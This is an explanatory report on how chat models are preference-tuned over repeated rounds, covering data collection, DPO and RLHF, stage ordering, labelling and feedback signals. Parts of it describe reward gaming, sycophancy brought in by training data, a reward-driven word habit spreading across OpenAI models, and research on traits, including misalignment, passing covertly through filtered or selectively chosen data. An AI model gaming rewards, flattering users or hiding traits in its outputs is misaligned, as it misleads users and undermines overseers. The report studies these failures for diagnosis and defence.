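# Production alignment pipelines: data curation, checkpoint selection, release tests and monitoring across repeated preference tuning

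## What a pipeline adds to a single training run

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons. A person, or a model used in their place, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like it more likely. The developer first trains a base model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. All later training, including preference tuning, is called post-training. Companies with chat assistants repeat their post-training on changing data, and each time they have to decide which of the resulting models, if any, to release. A production alignment pipeline is the whole process of collecting data, training, comparing the saved models, testing them, releasing one and monitoring its behavior.

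The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) traces a shift from fairly simple instruction tuning to multi-stage systems. It argues that progress now depends more on how the stages fit together than on any one training objective. The objectives still need to be discussed first here, because much of a pipeline exists to catch their failures.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

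Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step. Given a prompt and a target answer, training raises the probability of each token in the target. A person may have written the target, though in recent recipes another model usually has. Because SFT teaches only by example, it can't show the model that one decent answer is better than another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) notes that people also tend to find it easier to compare answers than to write a good one themselves.

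A comparison consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. To learn from many of them, developers need a rule connecting choices to some underlying quality, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins 73% of the time. If they score 102 and 101, A still wins 73% of the time, because only the difference counts. This has practical consequences. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon post-trained an open model, ran one scoring model over several public preference datasets. The rejected answers in one dataset averaged 12.08 and the chosen answers in another averaged −4.23. It would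 be a mistake to conclude that the first dataset's losers were better than the second's winners, since the scores have no shared zero.

A reward model is a network that produces these scores. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, then train it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

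Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left alone, the process can wander off to strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. So the standard objective includes a charge for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which tuning began:

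maximise: average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

KL here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers sampled from the model being trained, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under that model and its probability under the reference. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become e² (about 7.4) times more likely loses 0.2 points of reward. Rafailov and colleagues say this penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

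### The DPO shortcut, with one pair worked through

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(r / β)

Turn this around to solve for r, and the score equals β times the log-ratio between the best model and the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses differences between two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. That leaves a loss with nothing in it but the model, the reference and the comparisons:

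loss = −log σ(β × (h(chosen) − h(rejected)))

where h(y) = log(model probability of y / reference probability of y).

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The modelled preference is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, about 0.55. The table shows this pair alongside some others.

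| Situation | h(chosen) | h(rejected) | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| The worked pair | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 |
| Both answers now less likely | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 |
| A confident preference | +15 | −7 | 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 |

The DPO loss can be the same for the worked pair as for a pair where both answers have become less likely. It can keep falling while the chosen answer loses probability throughout training, as long as the rejected answer loses more. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has become more likely to write good answers, which is one reason developers also measure the result in other ways.

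DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, which another model may have written. Zhao and colleagues call this off-policy learning, as opposed to on-policy learning, which uses answers the current model has just produced. The difference matters for repeated tuning because an improved model makes new mistakes, and the old pairs may contain none of them, so developers have to collect new pairs.

### Where the training script stops

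The rest of this report uses four terms with fixed meanings. A stage is one training step with its own data and objective, such as SFT or DPO. A round is one full cycle of collecting data, training, evaluating and choosing a model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. A candidate is a checkpoint, or an average of several checkpoints, proposed for release. A stage can produce dozens of checkpoints, and a round may end with no candidate.

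A training script takes starting weights, a dataset and some settings, and returns new weights. It does not check where the data came from. In Chang and colleagues' SFT stage, the script ran for 7,112 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100. Training loss was lowest at the end, but scores on held-out tests had flattened long before, so the team took the checkpoint from step 3,799 into the next stage. The pipeline covers that choice, as well as which data may be used and who can block a model's release.

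How often a company can repeat this process depends on how much compute each round takes, which varies widely. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-training its Italian-English model took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU hours, or 1.6%. The SFT stage of Rufus-Air alone ran for about 13 days on 512 GPUs, or roughly 160,000 GPU hours.

A bad data choice at one stage can also affect the finished model, because each later stage starts from the model the previous one produced. The Allen Institute for AI's open model family, documented in *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, went through SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version sided with a user when it shouldn't after each stage. The rate more than doubled after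 the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote every chosen answer and a much smaller one wrote every rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's answers would be better. Training on those pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

Tracing a trait to the training stage that produced it requires the intermediate models. Even with them, a single sequence of stages mixes the effect of the current stage with the effects of earlier ones. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either of two later methods, and SFT followed by both in each order. Few production teams could justify the expense of running their full pipeline five ways.

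### Llama 3's six rounds

The most useful published example of a repeated loop is from 2024, which makes it history by the standards of the field. Meta had already worked this way on the previous generation. *Llama 2* (2023) describes successive versions from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, with PPO entering only toward the end of the series. For the next generation, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds, each of which went roughly like this:

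1. Annotators held conversations with the models. For each prompt they saw two answers from two different models, often with different training data behind them, and marked the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could then edit the winning answer to improve it further. About 82% of the comparisons were general English and 7% were coding.
2. The team trained a reward model on all the preference data it had gathered so far, leaving out pairs in which the two answers were close.
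3. The best chat model from the previous round, or the best one for a particular skill, wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each annotation prompt. The team kept the answer with the highest reward-model score. This is rejection sampling.
4. Those answers went into SFT, together with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated material.
5. DPO followed, with β at 0.1. Here the team used mainly the newest batches of comparisons, since the best recent models had written the answers in them.
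6. The team averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or settings, and put several models before the annotators for the next round. As the models improved, it also made the prompts harder.

Old comparisons remain useful for training a reward model, which has to score all sorts of answers. DPO directly changes the current model's probabilities, so Meta wanted pairs that resembled what that model would write. It also added a term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely. This guards against the case in the table where both answers become less likely. Meta tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

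Meta describes starting SFT from the pretrained checkpoint, so each round passed mostly data to the next, in the form of answers from its best model and people's opinions of them. The choice of best model therefore determines both which model the team has now and which one generates training data for the next round.

In 2024, Meta found that training its largest model on coding data the model had generated itself did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. The team got better results by running and testing each generated solution, feeding errors back to the model for another attempt, and keeping only the dialogues that passed every check. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but right after correction. Meta used this method to clean training data, and two years later most stages in many recipes use the same idea.

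### The order of stages in 2026

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's answers with a program instead of a reward model. The program compares a maths answer with a known one or runs tests on code. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) groups training methods by what judges the output. In its account, SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgement using a program. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to one prompt and trains the model toward those that score above the group's average.

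Rufus-Air shows how much the order of training stages has changed. It runs eight stages in sequence, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, and preference tuning comes last.

| Stage | Source of the training signal | Score before and after, on one target benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 9 million public examples | no earlier stage to compare with |
| Reasoning | answer-checking programs | science questions (GPQA), 68.2 to 73.5 |
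| Coding | software tests | LiveCodeBench, 68.6 to 75.9 |
| Instruction following | programs plus a model as judge | Multi-challenge, 31.1 to 55.8 |
| General agent | rule-based checks | retail customer service (Tau2), 74.0 to 83.8 |
| Coding agent | software tests | SWE-bench Verified, 65.6 to 67.8 |
| Search agent | a model as judge | BrowseComp, 34.2 to 37.2 |
| RLHF | a learned reward model | creative writing (Arena-Hard), 38.6 to 53.0 |

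Chang and colleagues order the stages by how easily the model could game the reward. A learned reward model on an open-ended task is much easier to game than a unit test, so they run RLHF last, where it has the least time to do damage. Instruction following is a partial exception. Its reward includes a model's judgement, but they run it fourth because, they argue, the model already does nearly what the stage asks and has little room to cheat. This order is sensible, but they acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from training experience rather than full ablations. A run with RLHF moved to the middle would test the principle better than the success of a single sequence does. They also point out that the order does nothing to protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same weights.

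The RLHF stage uses an existing open reward model and about 76,000 prompts from a public dataset, with no new human labels. The team tried other prompt sets first and found that the reward model could not reliably score complicated instructions or agentic tasks. They ended up using preference tuning where no program can check the answer, mainly to make replies concise, helpful and harmless.

Other developers use different orders. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also puts RLHF after its checkable stages, which include training across 21 environments and a separate stage for software engineering. Olmo 3 puts preference tuning before RLVR, as does *Limite 1B* (2026), which then alternates reinforcement learning with short SFT stages and weight averaging. These orders carry different risks. A flaw from an early preference stage reaches users only if it survives later training, and the Olmo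 3 sycophancy result shows that it can. If preference tuning comes last, any flaws it introduces are present in the candidate, and only tests are left to catch them.

Some pipelines have no preference stage. The coding model in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes from SFT to a final stage of reinforcement learning on about 260,000 prompts. According to the report, every prompt allows a clear programmatic check, so a reward model would only add noise. But the report also lists a model acting as judge among its graders, for free-form outputs, which presumably reintroduces some of that noise. One experimental variant in *Olmo 3* skips SFT too and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

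The KL penalty is also becoming less common. Mellum 2 omits it, and its report notes that recent large open systems have converged on doing the same. That seems reasonable where a program does the scoring, since the penalty's original purpose was to keep the model where a learned reward is accurate. But the question isn't settled. Chang and colleagues set the penalty to zero for reasoning but kept a small one for the search agent, where entropy, a measure of the randomness in the model's choices, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty and only to 0.94 with it.

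Pipelines no longer always follow a single chain. Llama 3 had a separate coding expert that helped to produce data, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) makes such specialists the main structure of the pipeline. DeepSeek trains more than ten, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then merges them by on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers, and training minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists. KL divergence, previously used as a penalty to limit how far a model drifted, is here the training objective. *DeepSeek-V4* states that this method avoids the performance losses that come from averaging weights or mixing every kind of reinforcement learning in one run. It also leaves the developer with ten or more models to version and test before the final model exists.

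### What developers leave unpublished

Nearly all of this comes from developers who release their weights, and even they leave a lot out. Chang and colleagues complain that published recipes are "still reported thinly" and often read more like a system card (the document of test results that accompanies a release) than a procedure another team could follow. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* model card outlines the two-part training process but lists both the collection and the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

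The companies with the most widely used closed models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish less about training than Meta does. They release system cards and occasional accounts of failures, and OpenAI has outlined the reviews that a ChatGPT update goes through. They have not published a round-by-round account like Meta's, with the number of comparisons, the rule for choosing between checkpoints and the number of candidates that failed. Outsiders therefore mostly have to infer whether a practice that works in Rufus-Air or Llama 3 also works in ChatGPT or Claude, and the inference gets weaker as the internal pipelines diverge from the published ones.

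## Preference data from one round to the next

Each round of Llama 3 tuning passed mostly data to the next. A preference dataset therefore has to stay useful for models that did not exist when annotators labelled it, and a fault that one model introduces into the data can remain after that model is replaced.

### From a prompt to a labelled pair

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few accounts with counts for every source. The team took prompts from its SFT data, from public collections it had only partly used for SFT, and from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, minus the items that overlapped with a benchmark. They added constraints to some prompts to train the model to follow precise instructions.

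For each prompt, they had four models, picked at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones, write an answer each. In part of the data, one of the answers came from their own SFT model. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and a random pick from the lower-rated answers became the rejected one. The SFT prompts alone produced 96,911 pairs by other models and 19,444 that included an answer from their own. With other sources added, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302.

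Pair counts are easy to inflate because four answers to one prompt allow six pairs. The team could expand about 64,000 pairs to 383,000 this way without adding prompts, but the larger set did no better on average, and scores fell slightly on some tests. New prompts did help, and those the model had not seen in SFT helped slightly more than those it had.

A company with a live product has far more prompts than it can label. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team filters users' conversations for privacy and safety, turns each prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar texts close together), and prunes prompts whose embeddings are too close together. It then adjusts the sample so that at least 10% of prompts are opening turns, because these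 form a user's first impression, and no character supplies more than 3%, however popular. The team also tracks language, region, conversation length and what the user was trying to do.

The team also wants hard prompts. It first picked prompts whose answers had the lowest average reward, but this overrepresented role-play and romantic conversations fourfold, because longer conversations got lower scores whatever the quality of the answers. Reward scores have no shared zero, so their averages can't be reliably compared across prompts. The team now samples several answers to each prompt and looks at the spread of their scores. A prompt whose answers score −6.1, −6.0 and −5.9 has a low average but gives the model little to learn from, while one with scores of 1, 4 and 7 separates good answers from bad.

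### Labels, and how far people agree on them

Meta's annotators see a character's description, the conversation so far and the answers to judge. Some work on finished conversations, and others chat with the character and rate its answers turn by turn. They rank the answers, mark refusals of harmless requests and repeated stock phrases, and can rewrite poor answers.

A model judge is cheaper than human annotators. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues tried five judges on the same 10,000 prompts, and the DPO models trained on the judges' preferences averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across their benchmarks. These similar averages don't show that the judges share the same biases. The team chose GPT-4o partly for its price and speed. A written rubric makes a judge more consistent by replacing one general question with several specific ones, and the four ratings in *Tülu 3* amount to a short rubric.

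The ratings also contain something that a bare verdict loses. Suppose the four means are 4.75, 4.5, 3.25 and 2. Depending on the random pick, the chosen answer beats its rival by 0.25 or by 2.75, and the ordinary DPO loss treats both pairs alike. Llama 3's annotators recorded strength directly, in four grades. Llama 2's reward models had used such grades inside the loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

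where the margin m is larger for clearer preferences. With a score gap of 1, the plain loss is 0.31. With m at 1 it is 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought less and less as the data grew, but a team that has stored the grades can always change its mind.

Preference strength is only worth recording if labellers roughly agree. Two labellers who pick at random between two responses agree half the time, so raw agreement overstates how reliable the labels are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two labellers agree on 75% of pairs and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

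Having more people label each pair gives more accurate labels but requires more judgements. If three labellers each independently pick the better answer 70% of the time, all three agree on 37% of pairs (0.7³ + 0.3³) and are right on about 93% of those. Keeping only the unanimous pairs requires about eight judgements for every pair kept.

Nie and colleagues tested whether it is worth paying three annotators to judge each pair. They collected three votes per pair on a sample of user traffic, then trained one reward model on the unanimous pairs and another on a single randomly picked vote per pair. Training on unanimous pairs left accuracy against single votes unchanged at 59.0%, but raised accuracy against unanimous pairs from 66.8% to 70.9%. The model trained on single votes did just as well against unanimous pairs, at 71.0%.

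In the toy example, a true gain of five points in accuracy shows up as two points when 70% of the test labels are right, and as more than four when 93% are right. Random mistakes mostly average out over a large training set, but they shrink the gains measured on a test, so the held-out set is the sensible place for triple labelling. The team adds that engagement is a matter of taste and that factual work may need stricter agreement in training too. Unanimous pairs are presumably also easier, which would raise any model's accuracy on them.

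### Faulty pairs and uneven mixtures

Consistent annotator bias doesn't average out, so if annotators slightly prefer longer answers with more emojis, thousands of pairs will teach the model to write that way. Meta's team discards pairs whose answers differ too much in length or emoji count. It also counts such features separately in chosen and rejected answers to find any gap between them before training starts.

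Cleaning the answers may not be enough. Nie and colleagues stripped every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that using emojis could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attributed this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and they now clean the prompts as well.

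Some faults appear only when the data is sorted by language. Meta's characters often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and the reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. Extra preference pairs for the reward model and new training examples from failed conversations cut these failures from 75% to 1.5%.

Developers mostly decide how much each source should contribute by trial and error. The *Tülu 3* team, for example, kept the mixture with the best scores. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) offer a more principled method based on the Shapley value from game theory, which credits a source with the improvement it brings, averaged over every order in which the sources could be added. Suppose a model scores 50 untuned, 56 with source A, 54 with source B and 57 with both. A adds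 6 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 4.5. The same calculation gives B a value of 2.5.

The trouble is cost. *Tülu 3* lists eight sources, and trying every combination would take 255 tuned models. Tamine and colleagues prove that, for DPO and similar losses, perfect training makes the effects of the sources add up:

score under a combination = log p₀ + sum over its sources of (log pᵢ − log p₀)

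Here p₀ is an answer's probability under the untuned model and pᵢ is its probability after tuning on source i alone. If an answer has a log-probability of −40 untuned, −38 after source A and −43 after source B, its reconstructed log-probability after tuning on both is −41, up to a constant shared by all answers to that prompt. Eight tuned models are then enough for the reconstruction, though it is approximate because real training is never perfect. A source's value also changes with the reward model used to measure it. This still looks like a way to find which source caused a fault that takes little compute.

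### Why comparisons go stale

Meta added new batches of comparisons about once a month in late 2024 and retrained its reward models each time. The table shows how often each reward model, tested on finished conversations, picked the answer annotators had preferred.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
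| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model lost most of its advantage over random guessing within a month. The loss was greater on live chats, where the September model scored 60.8% on its own batch and between 50.0% and 51.3% on the later ones. But the old comparisons were still correct. The December model was at least as accurate on September's batch as the September model had been, which Nie and colleagues credit to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. Accuracy fell on later batches because the old data didn't cover what the newer models wrote and what people were asking by then.

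DPO also doesn't adjust for a pair's age. Every pair starts with the same loss, even if the model would never write either answer.

The remedy is on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts answers from a recent checkpoint. Generating these answers continually requires a judge throughout training, so many teams generate a batch beforehand and mix it with older preference pairs.

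Several controlled studies have measured how much this helps. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same prompts and automatic labeller for three small models, and varied only which models had written the answers. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares answers with those of a reference model.

| DPO training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
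| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models' answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Its own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models' answers, twice | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models' answers, then its own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama 3 reached its best score, 44.5, after two rounds of training on its own answers. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, improved immediately when trained on its own answers, but improved more when trained on other models' answers. After one round on other models' answers, it gained more from a round on its own than from another round on theirs. Phi-2 ended below its starting point in every sequence that included its own answers. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people like, and later needs good answers close to what it already writes.

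*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports the same split. Pairs from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct improved Mistral-Base more than its own pairs did, but the already tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it improved more with their own.

Whether a model does better with its own answers or other models' also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Training on its own answers rather than other models' raised its win rate by 5.7 points in maths and 7.0 in coding, but lowered it by 2.9 in creative writing and 3.3 in recommendations. A half-and-half mixture with the same number of pairs scored 29.4 overall, against 27.3 with only its own answers and 27.9 with only other models'. On a second model, an SFT checkpoint from *Tülu 3*, the mixture scored 20.6, against 15.2 with only its own answers and 14.2 with only other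 models'.

A production team chooses between fresh data and last quarter's pairs, which come from its own earlier and usually weaker model. These studies instead compare fresh data with answers from other models, which are often stronger. Meta's live test comes closest to the production team's choice. The team trained two copies of one checkpoint with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement per active user and scored 1.6% higher on the measure of how many users were active. Both copies wrote fresh answers during training, so only the conversations were old, and engagement isn't the same as quality. Even so, I expect that using old answers as well would widen the gap.

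### What to record about each pair

When a fault turns up, someone has to find the preference pairs that caused it. This is possible only if the team recorded the right information about the pairs when it made them.

| Record for each pair | What it helps to find out |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt source, language and date | whether the fault came in with one dataset, region or period |
| Answering model, with its system prompt and sampling settings | which model wrote the text, and under what instructions |
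| Labeller: a person, or a judge model and its rubric version | whether the fault follows one labeller |
| Every vote and rating | how strong the preference was and who disagreed |
| Version of each filter, and what it removed | whether the cleaning itself caused the fault |
| Rounds and stages that used the pair | which models the fault may already have reached |

A corrected dataset needs a new version number, and the old version has to stay available so that people can retrain on both and check that the correction worked. The system prompt and the filters are probably the easiest entries to neglect, and both matter in the cases below.

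### Thumbs up and thumbs down

User clicks differ from annotator labels as evidence because a user who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down sees only one answer and chooses when to rate it, whereas an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt. The usual way to learn from these clicks is to train a classifier that predicts whether a given answer will get one.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers satisfy users and 100 don't. If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied ones click a rating button, the company gets nine thumbs up and five thumbs down. The ratings are 36% negative, though only 10% of the answers were unsatisfactory. If a redesign of the button then doubled clicks from satisfied users, the negative share would fall to 22% with no change in the model.

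Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks leave out users who don't rate responses, including those who give up and leave, and developers who reach the model through software without rating buttons. The clicks also don't reveal errors that users believed, so a confident wrong answer may well get a thumbs up.

Nie and colleagues found more specific problems in Meta's data. Users rarely rewarded clarifying questions and clicked on the final answer instead, so the classifier learned to favour long answers over clarifying questions. Many users clicked at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team links this to the kind of sycophancy that made OpenAI withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. The classifier also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns.

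The ratio of positive to negative clicks also varied by activity. If romantic role-play drew 90% thumbs up and image requests 50%, a classifier could reach 70% accuracy on an even mix just by recognising the activity. Meta's team decided not to use these signals as rewards in reinforcement learning. It uses two of them, the thumbs up and whether the user continues within ten minutes, as extra scores when ranking answers for SFT.

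*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives a more favourable account, using heart reactions as the reward. Heart reactions are rare but unambiguous, and they correlate with longer-term measures such as whether users come back.

People also react in words, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines these follow-up messages, described in its title as "noisy as a learning signal". *Learning through Discernment* (2026) deals with the noise by having a model first decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort. Only clear verdicts get a score, from 0 for wrong to 100 for exactly right. This seems sensible, though it further limits the evidence to feedback from people who say plainly what they think.

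### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a fault getting into a company's training data. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked those investigating the complaints to include them in their check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming, and nobody pursued them for some months.

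Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI split the mentions by system prompt and found them concentrated among users who had picked the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, making the word about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere.

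The instructions explained part of this, but not why the habit grew from model to model. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained the words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets it scored the creature answers higher. (That figure counts datasets, and OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were.)

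The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose with that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A later search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI measured all of that, but it inferred how the pieces connect. In its explanation, the reward taught the habit under one prompt, the habit spread to other prompts, model-written answers containing it went into SFT data, and SFT made the next model more likely to repeat it. The first step is well supported. The parallel rise makes the spread likely, although something else in the same training could have pushed up both rates. The evidence for the loop through SFT data is weaker. OpenAI showed that the words were in the data,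 but published neither a count nor a comparison run without those examples. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4. This is consistent with the loop but doesn't rule out other causes.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. For that model, the company added an instruction to Codex forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

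### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Anyone could search for the goblins once somebody had noticed them, but a trait can also pass from model to model without leaving such words behind. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes their experiment, in which a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Cloud's team removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broader misalignment also passed through numbers, even after the team had filtered out those with sinister associations.

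The condition was that teacher and student share a starting model. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that, under this condition, one small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. In a simplified version, let the teacher be the shared model plus a small change δ in its weights, and let J describe how outputs respond to small changes in weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, and a step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJδ. The inner product of that step with δ is proportional to |Jδ|², which is never negative, whatever the prompts.

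Repeated tuning can easily meet this condition. In each round of Llama 3's tuning, training started from the same pretrained checkpoint and used answers that the previous round's model had written. Nobody has published a measurement of how much passes from one model to the next in a full pipeline of this kind, where the answers come from many sources and a reward model selects among them.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tie it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With a medium-sized add-on, the rate at which a student model named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. With a very small one, the rate fell to 1.0%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between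 training and testing.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer while training all the weights, although in a model with only 160 million parameters. Transfer didn't require a shared starting model, but it was much more frequent and stronger with one. With the same model as teacher and student, 97% of runs showed more of the trait than any control run, typically by 35 points. With different initial weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% did, typically by less than one point. The effect also appeared, with less training, in on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek-V4 uses to merge its specialists.

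The more worrying results for preference data concern labels and selection. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write number sequences, while a judge built on the same model and instructed to love cats only chose between them. After DPO, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points above a control, or 7.9 points below it when the labels were reversed. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. The judge chose by comparing the probabilities it gave each sequence with and without its instructions, which is a more sensitive method than the written verdicts most pipelines use.

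*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selects 25,000 pairs from 740,000 ordinary ones without changing any answers or labels. The selection favours pairs where a sycophantic system prompt would increase a small model's preference for the chosen answer. DPO on that subset made models more sycophantic than DPO on a random subset did, including models other than the one used for the selection. Because the filter caused this fault, its version belongs in the record.

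### What a word filter can and cannot remove

A word filter suits the goblin habit because the habit is the use of a particular word. The filter is easy to run, and it keeps the habit from passing from one model's answers into the next model's data. But someone has to know which words to filter, and OpenAI's list grew as it investigated. A crude filter also removes legitimate mentions of frogs. If the reward stays in place, the model will learn the habit again or start mentioning another whimsical creature that isn't on the list.

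Word filters do very little against subliminal transfer. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models that favored particular animals paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded any paraphrase that contained a related word or that a model judge scored 0.95 or lower for faithfulness. Students still shifted toward dolphins by 19.1 points and toward eagles by 11.1, though the effects for three other animals were small or uncertain. The shift toward dolphins was 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's kept between 40% and 92% of the effect, and such numbers contain nothing a filter could identify and remove.

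Filtering by origin is more promising. If a team knows which model generated each answer, it can test that model directly and drop all of its answers if the model fails, though the team may lose most of a round's data. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance for this reason.

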